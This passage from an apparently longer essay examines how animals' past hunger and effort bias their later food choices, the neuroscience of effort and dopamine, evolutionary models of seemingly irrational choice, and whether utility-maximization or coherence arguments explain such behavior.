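Marsh, Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik (2004), in *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings*, trained twelve starlings to peck two colored keys for food, one in sessions when the birds were hungry and the other in sessions when they had already eaten. Both keys gave identical rewards, and each bird earned the same number from each. When the birds later had a choice, they preferred the key they had learned to peck while hungry.

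Other species, including fish, do the same. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes an experiment by Aw and colleagues in which fish found food in one arm of a Y-shaped maze when hungry and in the other when nearly full, with only one arm open at a time. After an average of 65 training trials, 11 fish had 24 trials in which they could choose either arm. They preferred the arm they associated with hunger, whether or not they were hungry during the test.

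*Locust research could tell us why Elvis preferred peanut butter sandwiches* (2006) reports that locusts later preferred peppermint-flavored grass if they had eaten it when hungry and lemon-flavored grass when less hungry. When the researchers swapped the flavors, the locusts preferred lemon, so they didn't just like peppermint.

Biologists call this state-dependent learned valuation, because how much an animal values an option depends on the condition it was in when it learned about the option. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* (Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro, 2022) reviews such experiments on starlings, pigeons, fish and grasshoppers, and reports that the animals' preferences changed with their hunger at the time of learning but not with their hunger at the time of choice.

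The square-root curve shows how this could happen. Suppose a bird encounters one key when its reserves are 1 and the other when they are 9. Each time, it remembers how much benefit it felt from a unit of food, and it later chooses the key with the higher remembered benefit.

| Reserves at the time of choice | Real benefit of one unit from either key | Stored value of the key met while hungry | Stored value of the key met after eating |
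|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.16 |

The bird prefers the "hungry" key in both rows, because the stored values don't change with its present reserves. The real benefit does change, but it is always the same for both keys. If R stands for the bird's present reserves, the difference between choosing one key and choosing the other is

√(R + 1) − √(R + 1) = 0

for any value of R. Nor does this depend on the square root. Any outcome utility over present reserves, food and delay gives the two keys the same value, because they lead to the same outcome. Present hunger can change how much the bird wants food, but it can't give the bird a reason to prefer one key.

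A starling that always picks the same key could still be coherent, because an agent that is indifferent between two options loses nothing by choosing either one. To find out whether the birds were indifferent, an experimenter has to make the key they prefer slightly worse and see whether they still choose it.

*State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice* (Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2005) varied the delay before food arrived. Starlings encountered one key while hungry and another after eating. The key they encountered after eating always delivered food after 10 seconds, while the "hungry" key took 10, 12.5, 15 or 17.5 seconds, depending on the treatment. The birds strongly preferred the "hungry" key when the delays were equal. This preference weakened as the key's delay grew but disappeared only at 17.5 seconds, so at 12.5 and 15 seconds the birds still tended to choose the longer wait.

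A tie-breaking habit can't explain this preference, because a bird that was indifferent between equal delays would choose the faster key as soon as the delays differed. A bird that chooses a 15-second delay over a 10-second one waits 5 extra seconds. When the slower key's delay was 17.5 seconds, the birds chose each key about equally often, so they still waited an average of 3.75 seconds longer than necessary. Pompilio and Kacelnik also report that the preference didn't come from a failure to learn the delays.

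The point of indifference roughly indicates how strong the bias was. If starlings compare options by value per second of delay, indifference between 17.5 seconds on the "hungry" key and 10 seconds on the other means they valued food from the "hungry" key 1.75 times as much. On the square-root curve, reserves of 1 and 4 at the time of learning would produce almost exactly that ratio (0.41 to 0.24). The curve is only an illustration, but it shows that a moderate difference in past hunger could produce a bias this strong.

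Present hunger therefore cannot make the birds' choices coherent when the options differ only in their history, or when the preferred option is slightly worse. Whether the stored value should count as part of the bird's internal state is a separate question.

Stored values also complicate the decoy experiment, because the starlings kept learning about the sources in the same sessions in which they chose between them. Birds with the lean decoy were hungrier both while learning and while choosing, so their stronger preference for the large portion could have come from present hunger, from values stored while hungry, or from both. The gradual change over a session suggests that present hunger had some influence, since the birds had already had many sessions to learn. But they could also have been updating their stored values during the session. A clean test would train all the birds at one level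 of hunger and vary it only when they choose between the large and small portions.

### When present needs still matter

Animals don't always rely on the value they stored. In an experiment by Kent Berridge and Jay Schulkin, which *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* also describes, rats with enough sodium in their bodies learned that one cue signaled salt and another signaled fructose. After the researchers depleted the rats' sodium, the rats consumed more in response to the salt cue but not the fructose cue. Rats can respond this way even if they have never lacked sodium before, so they don't need to taste salt while short of sodium to learn that it has become valuable.

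The salt result shows that selection can produce animals that value things according to their present needs. The starlings' failure to do this with food therefore can't be due to a limit that applies to all animals and all needs. But salt may be a special case, governed by a separate appetite.

The evidence from monkeys is harder to interpret. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* found that monkeys' preferences among foods were stable across levels of hunger. The monkeys may have been using stored values, but if hunger makes every food more attractive to a similar degree, their ranking would stay the same even if they recalculated the values each time.

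A simulation in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* suggests how the starlings' bias might depend on their training. The simulated animal learns separately about the good and bad effects of eating, then weighs the good effects more heavily when it is hungry. If it always met one food when hungry and another when full, it preferred the first, like the real fish. But if its hunger varied while it learned about a food, one version of the model learned the actual amount of food and could adjust the food's value to its present needs.

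In the experiments on starlings and fish, the animals met each food source at only one level of hunger. A wild bird that visits the same bush before and after eating has a better chance to learn the food's value separately from its own hunger. The simulation doesn't show that starlings learn this way, but it predicts that the bias would shrink if they met both keys at many levels of hunger, which an experiment could test.

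The other options in a setting can also affect the value an animal stores for an option. In another experiment that Kacelnik and colleagues describe, starlings met keys with delays of 5 and 10 seconds in one setting and 10 and 20 seconds in another, always one at a time and without making choices. When the researchers later let them choose between the two 10-second keys, the birds preferred the one from the second setting, where it had been the better of the pair. When the delays in the second setting were 14 and 28 seconds instead, the birds were indifferent between the 14-second key and the 10-second key from the first setting.

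Kacelnik and colleagues think a 10-second key felt like good news in the slower setting and bad news in the faster one. This seems to conflict with the decoy experiment, where the third source had no detectable effect once intake was equal. But the decoy experiment shows only that, for those particular sources, differences in intake explained the shift better than the decoys did. It doesn't show that starlings always value an option independently of the other options.

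### Food that follows more work

Effort might affect stored values in the same way as hunger. *Modeling the Violation of Reward Maximization and Invariance in Reinforcement Schedules* describes an experiment in which starlings had to make either 4 or 16 one-meter flights to get the same reward. When they later chose between the cues for the two rewards, they preferred the cue that had followed 16 flights.

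The square-root curve can explain this if flying uses up reserves. Suppose a starling starts with reserves of 5 and uses one unit every four flights. It has 4 units left after the short journey of 4 flights and 1 left after the long journey of 16, so an extra unit of food is worth 0.24 after the short journey and 0.41 after the long one. Sixteen short flights surely don't use that much of a real bird's energy, but tiredness could also make food more welcome.

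Another possible explanation doesn't involve the bird's condition. *Modeling the Violation of Reward Maximization and Invariance in Reinforcement Schedules* presents a model of monkeys that must complete several trials before each reward. In the model, some of the value of earlier trials carries over to later ones, so the last trial of a long series has a higher value than the last trial of a short one. The model predicts that monkeys would later prefer the cue from the longer series, even if the reward and the remaining work were equal. So a preference for food that took more work doesn't by itself show that hunger or tiredness caused it.

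Kacelnik and colleagues compared the effects of effort and waiting in starlings. In two experiments, the birds had to wait for different lengths of time before they could make the response that produced food. In a third, they had to make different numbers of flights. The birds then chose between the food sources without having to wait or fly. They were indifferent between sources that had required different waits, but they preferred those that had required more flights.

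The mice in Restaurant Row spent time waiting and did little work, and the starling results give no reason to think that waiting raises the value of food the way effort does. The starlings also chose between sources with different histories, whereas the mice that had waited 5 and 15 seconds were at the same restaurant, which had offered them a random mix of delays on earlier visits. A value stored on those visits would be the same for both waits, so to explain the mice's behavior, the value would have to rise during the wait itself.

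The starlings' preference isn't quite sunk-cost sensitivity, because at the time of the test a starling hadn't just spent any effort on either source. It was choosing the source that used to follow hard work, but now without working for it. Tricia Clement, Thomas Zentall and colleagues used the term "work ethic" in 2000 for a preference they found in pigeons, but Kacelnik and colleagues similarly point out that the birds don't choose to work harder.

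Clement and colleagues' pigeons pecked either once or 20 times before a pair of colors appeared, one of which led to food. The birds later preferred the rewarded color that had followed 20 pecks. But the effect has been hard to reproduce. In 2007 Marco Vasconcelos, Peter Urcuioli and Karen Lionello-DeNolf reported six failed attempts to replicate it, in which the pigeons mostly showed no preference.

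White and Magalhães used this preference to explain the pigeon experiments on sunk costs, so these failures weaken their explanation. The explanation may still be right, but the best evidence for the preference comes from starlings that flew for their food, and only some pigeon experiments have found it.

### Dopamine after hard work

Researchers working with mice recently found a way that effort could change how much the brain values a reward. They measured dopamine, a chemical messenger that strengthens behavior that led to a reward. Stanford's *The neuroscience behind the sunk cost effect* describes two studies led by Neir Eshel, a psychiatrist at the university. In the first, published in Neuron in 2023, mice poked their noses into a hole to get either sugar water or direct stimulation of dopamine release. The researchers varied the size of the reward, and they either changed the number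 of pokes required, from one to nearly 50, or added foot shocks of varying strength.

Mice released more dopamine in the striatum, a part of the brain involved in motivation and movement, when a reward was larger. They also released more when they had to poke more times or endure a stronger shock to get it. A mouse that has to poke 50 times also waits longer for its reward, so the extra dopamine could be a response to the wait. The shocks help test this, because a stronger shock makes the reward more unpleasant to get without requiring more pokes.

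The second study appeared in Nature in January 2026 and traced the extra dopamine to another chemical messenger, acetylcholine. SFARI's *Acetylcholine Helps Dopamine Reward Hard Work* (2026), from an autism research funder, explains the experiment. Mice made increasing numbers of nose pokes for the same amount of sucrose, while fluorescent sensors recorded both chemicals in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. The researchers found the following sequence:

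1. When a reward followed a lot of work, nearby nerve cells released more acetylcholine.
2. The acetylcholine arrived just before the surge of dopamine at the reward.
3. It acted on receptors on the dopamine-releasing nerve fibers, which then released more dopamine.

Rewards that took little effort didn't get this boost. The researchers also used light to switch nerve cells on or off, and concluded that the boost arises within the nucleus accumbens rather than in the midbrain, where the dopamine cell bodies are.

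In the preprint *Cholinergic modulation of dopamine release drives effortful behavior* (2025), Touponse, Pomrenze and colleagues report that blocking the effect of acetylcholine reduced dopamine release only when effort was high. It also made the mice less willing to work hard, but they consumed easy rewards as before. This is good evidence that the mechanism affects behavior and isn't just a by-product of effort.

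Not every experiment has found more dopamine after more effort. *Neural representation and modulation of volitional motivation in response to escalating efforts* reports that the dopamine signal in the same part of the mouse brain fell as the required effort rose. Mice may get fuller and more tired as a task gets harder, and either could reduce the signal, but the conflict between these results needs a direct test. Walton and Bouret (2019), in *What Is the Relationship between Dopamine and Effort?*, conclude from earlier studies that dopamine mainly reflects future reward and is less sensitive to the effort an animal expects to make. Their conclusion is compatible with Eshel's results, which concern effort already made.

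Stanford presents the findings as a biochemical basis for the sunk-cost effect, and Eshel says that dopamine "could explain it," but the timing suggests a more limited role. The extra dopamine comes when the mouse receives the reward, after it has finished working, so it can't have kept the mouse working on that attempt. It could make the mouse more willing to work for the same reward next time. This would fit the idea that animals store a reward's value when they learn about it, and might explain why starlings prefer a source that once took 16 flights.

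A dopamine surge doesn't measure preference, so its link to the starlings' choices is uncertain. Stanford's article equates the surge with greater pleasure, but also quotes Eshel's warning that wanting something and liking it are different. To test the link, researchers could train mice on one reward source that requires many pokes and another that requires few, then let them choose when both require the same number. If blocking acetylcholine during training removed a preference for the source that had required more pokes, the acetylcholine mechanism would explain why mice learn to value that source more.

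The mice in Eshel's experiment may have given up because the remaining work seemed too much, regardless of how much they had already done. Whenever the requirement rose, they had more pokes left to make. This is a simpler explanation for their loss of willingness to work than a disregard for sunk costs. *Intersection of effort and risk* reviews experiments in which drugs that block dopamine made rats choose small, easy rewards over large ones that took more effort. Those rats were less willing to take on work they had yet to do.

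## What evolutionary models say selection favors

Selection has apparently not removed the starlings' habit of waiting longer than necessary for food from a key they first encountered while hungry. Houston and colleagues offer two explanations for seemingly bad decisions like this. The decision may be a side effect of a rule that does well overall, or biologists may have been wrong about which decision was best.

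Both explanations depend on the fact that selection acts on rules rather than single choices. Fawcett and colleagues give the example of the noisy miner, an Australian bird that searches for food in two ways. It hunts insects by following rules about how to move, because insects hide and move about, but it finds nectar by remembering places, because nectar is always in the same flowers. If an experimenter hid insects in the same spot every day, a miner that kept to its insect-hunting rule would look forgetful, though the rule would still be the right one for wild insects.

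Evolutionary explanations like this are easy to invent. *Irrational choice and the value of information* defends models of optimal behavior by arguing that biologists can use the models' failures to improve them. That is reasonable as long as the improved model could fail too. A convincing model has to describe an environment and show that the behavioral rule does better there than the alternatives that could realistically have evolved.

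### Valuing the food that came in hard times

In 2012 John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston published a model of why animals prefer food they encountered when hungry. Their simulated animal has energy reserves between 0 and 10. Conditions are either good or sparse, and the animal can't tell which. It chooses between a risky food source and a safe one, and the better choice depends on the conditions.

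The animal keeps a stored value for each source. When it eats, it updates that value using a perceived reward w, which depends on the real reward u and on its reserves r at the time:

w = u·e^(k(r − 5))

The perceived reward equals the real one when reserves are 5. The number k sets how hunger biases the perceived reward. If k is zero, hunger has no effect, and if k is negative, food seems better to a hungry animal. With k = −0.2 and a real reward of 1, the perceived reward is 1.82 at reserves of 2 and 0.55 at reserves of 8. If the animal moves its stored value a tenth of the way toward each new perceived reward, a stored value of 1 rises to 1.08 after a meal at reserves of 2, or falls to 0.95 after a meal at reserves of 8.

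In the simulations, k evolved to be negative. Fawcett and colleagues, who include the model's three creators, explain why. When conditions change slowly, low reserves are a sign that times are hard. A wrong choice is more likely to be fatal in hard times than in good times, so selection favors learning most from meals that came when reserves were low. In the starling experiments, the researchers decided when each bird was hungry, so its hunger didn't indicate which key was better. The same learning rule then produces a preference with no benefit.

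Halpern and Seeman (2016), in *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?*, object that much simpler rules do better in the model's own environment. The 2012 rule had a survival rate just below 80%. A two-state automaton, whose only memory is which of two states it is in, had a survival rate over 85%. Animals that always chose the safe source, which requires no memory, did best, at about 91%.

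These differences are very large by evolutionary standards. If fitness depended only on survival, an always-safe animal would leave about 14% more descendants than one with the 2012 rule. A variant with that advantage would go from 1% to 99% of the population in about 70 generations. The 2012 rule would therefore not last long in an environment like the model's if an always-safe variant could arise.

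It is less clear whether such a rule could arise. An animal can inherit "always choose the safe source" only if it can recognize the safe source without learning. That is easy to arrange in a simulation with two permanent sources, but a starling cannot tell whether a colored key is safe without learning. A bird that lives among unfamiliar foods has to learn their values, and the 2012 model suggests that, among animals that learn this way, those that give extra weight to meals eaten while hungry do better. Halpern and Seeman have shown that this weighting is not the best available rule, even in the environment designed to explain it. Neither result shows what selection favored in real starlings, because that depends on how wild food supplies vary and which other rules a starling's brain could have followed.

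*Trust your gut* (Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues, 2018), which shares two authors with the 2012 model, cites that model without answering the objection. But it supports one of the model's assumptions, that hunger carries useful information. The paper simulated a small bird trying to survive about 100 days of winter. When the bird foraged, it found food 70% of the time in good periods and 30% of the time in bad ones, and each period lasted 100 time steps on average. Foraging more intensively brought in more food but exposed the bird to predators.

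One kind of bird used Bayesian learning, the statistically ideal method, to calculate the probability that conditions were good from its every success and failure. Another kind relied only on its current reserves. With these settings, their chances of survival differed by 0.04%, and the difference stayed under 1% for most other settings. Bayesian learning gave a clear advantage only when the food supply changed drastically and fairly often, with periods of around 20 steps.

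Higginson and colleagues also tested birds in environments that changed faster or slower than the one their rule suited. Birds that knew the current conditions perfectly had the wrong expectations about what would come next, so they could do worse than birds that relied on their reserves.

The support for the 2012 model is indirect, though, because the birds in this simulation acted on their present hunger, whereas the starlings' preference came from hunger they no longer felt.

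### Choices that only look like mistakes

Sometimes an animal's choices seem irrational only because the observer is judging them by the wrong standard. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, showed that an animal that gets food as fast as possible can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, this requires that the options available now indicate what will be available soon, and that at least one option take a different amount of time to eat than the others.

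In a made-up example of how the circle can arise, a bird has ten minutes to feed. It meets two of the following three foods and can always spend any remaining time on seeds that yield 1 unit a minute.

- A yields 10 units, takes 4 minutes to eat, and stays available for 2 minutes if the bird leaves it.
- B yields 7 units, takes 3 minutes, and disappears at once if the bird leaves it.
- C yields 3 units, takes 1 minute, and disappears at once if the bird leaves it.

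| Foods on offer | If the bird starts with the first | If the bird starts with the second |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 + 6 of seeds = 16 | 7 + 7 of seeds = 14 |
| B and C | 7 + 7 of seeds = 14 | 3 + 9 of seeds = 12 |
| C and A | 3 + 10 from A + 5 of seeds = 18 | 10 + 6 of seeds = 16 |

The bird should take A over B, B over C, and C over A. It picks C in the last case because C takes only a minute and A will still be there afterward. An observer who wrote down only the first food chosen would record circular preferences, like the fruit trader's. But nobody could use them to take food from this bird, because it always chooses the sequence with the most food.

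Suppose an experimenter removes A as soon as the bird picks C. Picking C then yields 12 units instead of 16, and a bird that still picks it is making a real mistake. Fawcett and colleagues point out that laboratory tests of choice remove the same link between present and later options.

Unlike the starlings in the decoy experiment, whose hunger differed, the bird in this example is in the same condition in every row. Its choices vary because the options differ in what they let it eat next.

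Biologists can also be wrong about what selection maximizes. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) describes a case where animals that always do whatever gives them the most offspring on average die out. The animals nest either in a valley or on a plateau. In sunny seasons, which come 75% of the time, a valley nest yields three offspring and a plateau nest none. In rainy seasons the valley floods, and a plateau nest yields three offspring and a valley nest none.

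In Brennan and Lo's simulation, selection favored a lineage whose members often made the worse choice for themselves. Nesting in the valley was the better choice for any single animal. A lineage that always nested there grew from 10 animals to nearly 16 million in 13 generations, but the first rainy season killed them all. A lineage whose members each chose the valley with 75% probability had only about 31,000 animals just before the rain, but it survived and reached 174 million by generation 25.

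This happens because the rain hits every nest in the valley at once. When each animal's luck is independent of the others', selection in the same model favors the choice that produces the most offspring on average. A mouse that waits too long for a meal mostly affects its own food intake, so shared risk is unlikely to explain a sunk-cost bias.

### When past costs are worth considering

According to several models, taking past costs into account can even be beneficial. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that doing so is often rational for people, because past costs can carry information, affect a reputation, or limit the remaining money and time. Information is the most relevant reason for a foraging animal, since the time already spent may indicate how much is still to come.

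What it indicates depends on the habitat. The table gives the average wait still ahead of an animal in three imaginary habitats.

| Waits in the habitat | After waiting 5 seconds | After waiting 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Every length from 0 to 30 seconds is equally common | 12.5 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Each second, the wait has a 1 in 10 chance of ending | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Half of all waits last 10 seconds and half last 100 | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |

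In the first habitat, selection should favor animals that become more persistent as they wait. In the second, time already spent is irrelevant, and in the third, a long wait is a reason to leave. So the claim that past costs are informative predicts the reported bias only in species whose natural waits resemble those in the first habitat. Field biologists could check this by timing the waits.

In Restaurant Row, a tone signals the time left, so a mouse that still followed a rule from a habitat like the first one would make mistakes.

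An animal's past investment can also stand in for information it has forgotten. *Mnemonomics* (Baliga and Ely, 2011) models an investor whose project needs two stages of spending. By the second stage, the investor may not remember how good the project looked at the start, but an expensive first stage suggests it looked good, because the investor would only have paid for it if the forecast was good. A high past cost is therefore a reason to continue if the two stages' costs are unrelated, but it can be a reason to quit if an expensive first stage usually means an expensive second one.

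Ott and colleagues explain the Restaurant Row data with nearly the same reasoning, since an observer can infer from a mouse's long wait that it was probably keen on the food. In principle, a mouse that had forgotten how much it wanted the pellet could make the same inference. But it is hard to believe that a mouse would forget this in such a short time, at a restaurant whose flavor never changes.

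Coleman and Gross (1992) suggest that past effort can matter because it reduces what an animal can achieve in the future. They return to the digger wasps that fight longer over a burrow if they have put more katydids in it. A wasp that has brought three katydids has used more of her limited time and energy than one that has brought two. She can expect to stock less in the rest of her life, so her current burrow is worth more relative to what she could still achieve elsewhere.

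Suppose each wasp can catch ten katydids in her lifetime, and two wasps fight over a burrow of five. The burrow is worth five-sevenths of what the wasp that brought three can still catch, and five-eighths of what the wasp that brought two can still catch. The wasp that brought more therefore has a forward-looking reason to fight harder. This reason should matter most when the investment is a large part of a lifetime's effort, so it can't explain much about ten extra seconds of waiting. Mouse mothers that had nursed eight pups were no fiercer than those that had nursed four, which doesn't support this explanation either, although eight days of extra work may have been too little to change their prospects noticeably.

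Eswaran and Neary (2013), in *The Evolutionary Logic of Honoring Sunk Costs*, propose that one bias may have evolved to correct another. In their model, early humans had an impulsive, older part of the brain that undervalued delayed rewards. Someone who had cleared land for a crop might therefore abandon it for a smaller, immediate reward. Selection could reduce such losses by making the remaining work feel easier than it was.

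Their formulas give the following results for a crop of 4√l, where l is the effort still needed after clearing the land. Each unit of effort reduces fitness by 1 unit, and the impulsive part of the brain values the delayed crop and the work on it at 75% of their true value.

| How costly effort feels | Effort spent | Crop | Real benefit of finishing | Smallest prize that tempts the person away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
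| 1 (accurate) | 4 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 4.43 | 8.42 | 3.99 | 3.16 |
| 0.8 | 6.25 | 10 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

A person with accurate feelings gives up a crop worth 4 for any prize above 3. Making effort feel 5% smaller wastes only about 0.01 through overwork, but the person now resists prizes up to 3.16. Because a small distortion does almost no harm and prevents some bad decisions, Eswaran and Neary can prove that selection in their model always favors some undervaluation of the remaining effort. Selection favors a larger distortion only if temptations are common. For instance, if every prize were worth 3.1, the distortion in the last row would do better than accurate feelings only if a prize appeared more than about 28% of the time.

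Eswaran and Neary acknowledge that the model explains why people might persist after making an investment, but not why they would persist more after a bigger one, as sunk-cost sensitivity requires. In one of their examples, the best distortion first grows with the size of the investment and then shrinks, because larger temptations are rare.

In the paper's other model, one individual produces food, another tries to steal it, and they split it in proportion to their effort. If both perceive effort accurately and there are 100 units of food, each puts in effort worth 25 units and gets 50. Suppose instead that effort feels 20% smaller than it is to the producer and 20% greater than it is to the thief. The producer then puts in 30 and gets 60, while the thief puts in 20 and gets 40. The producer's net gain rises from 25 to 30, which gives it a stronger reason to produce food. As printed, the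 paper's formula for how much food the producer makes gives a negative amount, so the direction of this effect is more reliable than its size.

The bias can deter a thief only if the thief knows about it. Eswaran and Neary assume that each side can see how the other feels about effort, and note that people can't fully control their facial expressions. They also say that the model fits evidence on how animals defend territories. But the model gives an advantage to whoever produced the food, so it can't explain persistence in the digger wasps' fights, where both wasps had produced it. It also can't explain why a mouse keeps waiting alone for a pellet, since the mouse has no rival to discourage.

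Höffler (2005), in *Why humans care about sunk costs while animals don't*, concludes that animals do not care about sunk costs. In his model, an individual makes a first choice, learns what the circumstances are, and can then change course or stick with the choice regardless. Sticking with a bad choice acts as "self-punishment", which makes the population learn to avoid that choice sooner.

Suppose 50 animals inherit a good first choice and leave six offspring each, while another 50 inherit a bad one. The bad choosers leave four offspring each if they change course and two if they don't. The next generation contains 300 good choosers either way, along with 200 bad choosers if their parents changed course and 100 if their parents stuck with the bad choice. Good choosers therefore make up 60% of the population if the bad choosers change course and 75% if they stick. Sticking makes the population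 seem to adapt faster only because the bad choosers leave fewer offspring.

Höffler concludes that animals can never benefit from sunk-cost bias, but that risk-averse people sometimes can if a bad first choice occasionally leads to disaster. He assumes that animals don't have the bias, which later experiments have called into question. If they do, his model implies that faster learning isn't the reason.

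### How small a flaw selection can remove

A bias that brings no benefit could still survive if selection against it is weak. Population geneticists measure the strength of selection by the selection coefficient, s, which is the proportional difference a gene variant makes to the number of offspring. Luck also changes how common a variant is, since a flood or a hawk may kill an animal whatever genes it carries. These random changes, called drift, matter more in smaller populations. Drift largely overrides selection when s is smaller than about

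1/(2Nₑ)

where Nₑ is the effective population size, roughly the number of breeding animals in an idealized population with the same amount of drift. If Nₑ is 10,000, the threshold is 0.00005, or one offspring in 20,000.

If a mouse forages for ten hours a day, a sunk-cost bias that wastes ten seconds of it uses up 0.028% of its foraging time. If the mouse has proportionally fewer offspring as a result, and each copy of a better gene variant would save those ten seconds, then s is about 0.00028. This is more than five times the threshold, so selection can act on a loss of ten seconds a day. The table compares this case with a weaker and a stronger one, using the standard formulas for a population of 10,000.

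| Advantage of the better variant (s) | Chance that a single new copy takes over | Generations to go from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1 in 16,500 | Mostly a matter of luck |
| 0.00028 | 1 in 1,800 | 33,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 50 | 920 |

A variant with no advantage has a 1 in 20,000 chance of taking over, and the chance in the first row is only slightly higher. A flaw with so small an effect on fitness can last indefinitely or even become more common.

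The middle column also shows why selection may have to wait for a suitable variant. Even a useful mutation usually disappears by chance while it is still rare. If one gene copy in a million mutates in the right way each generation, the 20,000 copies in the population produce a better variant about once every 50 generations. Each such variant has a 1 in 1,800 chance of spreading, so one that succeeds takes about 90,000 generations to appear. If no single mutation can remove the flaw without damaging something else, the wait could be far longer.

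These delays are long compared with any experiment but short compared with the history of mammals. At three generations a year, even 200,000 generations take less than 70,000 years, and the ancestors of mice and monkeys separated more than 60 million years ago. If both inherited a sunk-cost bias that has wasted even ten seconds of their day ever since, slow selection alone does not explain well why it survived. The bias would have to waste less time than that in the wild, bring some benefit, or be unusually hard to remove.

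A flawed rule might reduce an animal's fitness only slightly because the situations that expose the flaw are rare. Higginson, Fawcett and Houston (2015), in *Evolution of a flexible rule for foraging that copes with environmental variation*, simulated 2,000 small birds for a million generations. Each bird had 20 genes that set how much fat it stored, one for each level of food supply from poor to rich. The food supply changed at random between generations, so any one gene mattered only about once in 20 generations. Even when using all 20 genes carried no penalty, mutations disabled an average of eight, and the birds managed almost as well with the setting of a neighboring gene.

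Better decisions may also need more brain tissue or energy. When Higginson and colleagues made each working gene add to the bird's energy use, for a total increase of 5% if all 20 worked, only about four stayed on. Most of these dealt with scarce food, where mistakes were dangerous. When the total was 50%, one or two stayed on, and with plentiful food the birds tried to store more than five times the ideal amount of fat. Except where food was very scarce, they survived almost as often as birds with the ideal rule, since too much fat is a less dangerous mistake than too little.

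This kind of flaw can last as long as the more accurate rule reduces reproduction more than its better decisions increase it. More time or a larger population wouldn't remove the flaw, because animals without it leave fewer offspring. The winter birds that relied on their reserves are a similar case. A survival difference of 0.04% is about eight times the drift threshold for a population of 10,000, so selection could favor ideal learning if the extra learning didn't itself reduce survival. If it reduced survival by more than 0.04%, selection would favor the simpler rule.

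Sunk-cost sensitivity is harder to explain by limits on an animal's mental machinery. A mouse that hears a tone indicating how long it has left to wait needs no extra machinery to ignore the time it has already waited. If anything, tracking that time takes more. In the wild, though, there is no such tone, and the time already spent may be an animal's easiest clue to how much longer the food will take.

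## Whether counting memory as internal state makes the behavior coherent

A defender of the coherence argument could count a mouse's memory of waiting as part of its internal state. A mouse that remembers waiting 15 seconds would then be in a different state from one that remembers waiting 5, so their choices would no longer conflict. This applies whether the mouse stays because it uses the memory as a clue or because it dislikes wasting time. But the same reasoning could make any behavior coherent, so it explains nothing unless there are limits on what counts as state.

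### Any behavior maximizes something

Utility functions have the same problem. Take any agent, and let its rule be a list of what it does in every situation, where a "situation" includes everything that has happened so far. Then give each complete history h a utility:

U(h) = 1 if every act in h follows the agent's rule

U(h) = 0 otherwise

Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to every history in which an agent follows its rule and 0 to all others. An agent that follows the rule is certain to get 1, the maximum, so it maximizes expected utility. If an observer has seen only one history, the function can simply assign 1 to what the agent did and 0 to everything else. The traveler who pays $150 to end up back in Berkeley maximizes a function of this kind. A mouse that leaves after 5 seconds and stays after 15 does too, as would a mouse that did the reverse.

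Rohin Shah argues that behavior can maximize a utility function without being aimed at a goal. Shah's example, which Ronny Fernandez discusses in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, is a robot that only twitches. The robot perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to the results of its actual twitches, but it isn't trying to achieve anything.

Fernandez accepts the proof but thinks utility functions can still be informative. He thinks we should describe a system as a maximizer only if this predicts its behavior more efficiently than a mechanical description. The easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is usually to work out which move would help it win, rather than working through its code. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the robot's behavior just as well as one that models the whole world and a utility function, and it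 is much shorter.

One objection is that the test depends on who is predicting, since many people predict their laptops best by imagining that they have goals. Comparing the lengths of the programs removes most of that dependence.

Fernandez's test is good at excluding the all-or-nothing function. If a mouse accepts waits of up to 18 seconds for banana and 12 for plain, two numbers summarize its response to 60 offers (30 delays for each flavor). The all-or-nothing function needs a separate entry for each offer. But the test doesn't exclude a history utility that subtracts a tenth of a point for every second of waiting the mouse abandons. That utility needs only one extra number, and it might predict the mouse's choices very well.

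Katja Grace's reply for AI Impacts applies here too. She argues that coherence depends on an agent's actual preferences as well as its behavior. She imagines an assistant program that wants its user to have a good gym membership and to keep their money. It weighs these aims inconsistently from one choice to the next, and so gives money away for nothing. The program doesn't pay because it likes paying gyms, though an observer could describe it that way, and its own preferences give it a reason to change. Grace grants that it isn't obvious what inside a creature counts as a preference. This is a serious difficulty with mice, because researchers mostly infer a mouse's preferences from its choices.

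AI Impacts lists Richard Ngo among those who agree with Shah. Someone who disagrees could require that utility depend only on the state of the world at a single moment, but this would exclude some sensible goals. A hiker may want to walk the length of a trail, and a snapshot of her at the end doesn't show whether she walked or took a bus. The requirement also excludes too little, because nobody is ever in exactly the same state twice. The traveler returns to Berkeley slightly older and with memories of three taxi rides, and she might value that state more than the one she started in. We can call her incoherent only if we decide that these differences don't matter.

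Knowing what an agent would do in other situations makes the claim that it maximizes utility partly testable again. Under the simple outcome utility, staying is worth 12 points minus the seconds left and leaving is worth 3, so the mouse should stay whenever it has fewer than 9 seconds left, whatever the original offer was. A mouse that regularly leaves with 6 seconds left doesn't have this utility function. But a function with a separate entry for every situation would pass any such test, because its entry for one situation implies nothing about the others. Evidence from other situations therefore helps only if the function has to treat some of them alike.

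### Any rule can do without the past

In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth imagines preferring New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. This apparent dependence on the past disappears if "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" are two different states, because the preference then depends only on the present state.

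This works for any rule with a memory. Let x be the situation an observer can see and m whatever the animal remembers:

act = f(x, m)

If we define the state as s = (x, m), the rule becomes

act = f(s)

and the past has dropped out. For the waiting mouse, x is "10 seconds left" and m is 5 or 15. The rule says to leave in state (10, 5) and stay in state (10, 15). A more complicated rule just needs a longer m.

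An animal's past can influence its choices only through something present in its body or surroundings when it chooses. So we learn nothing from finding that some internal state accounts for a choice unless we also know which state it is and what else it does.

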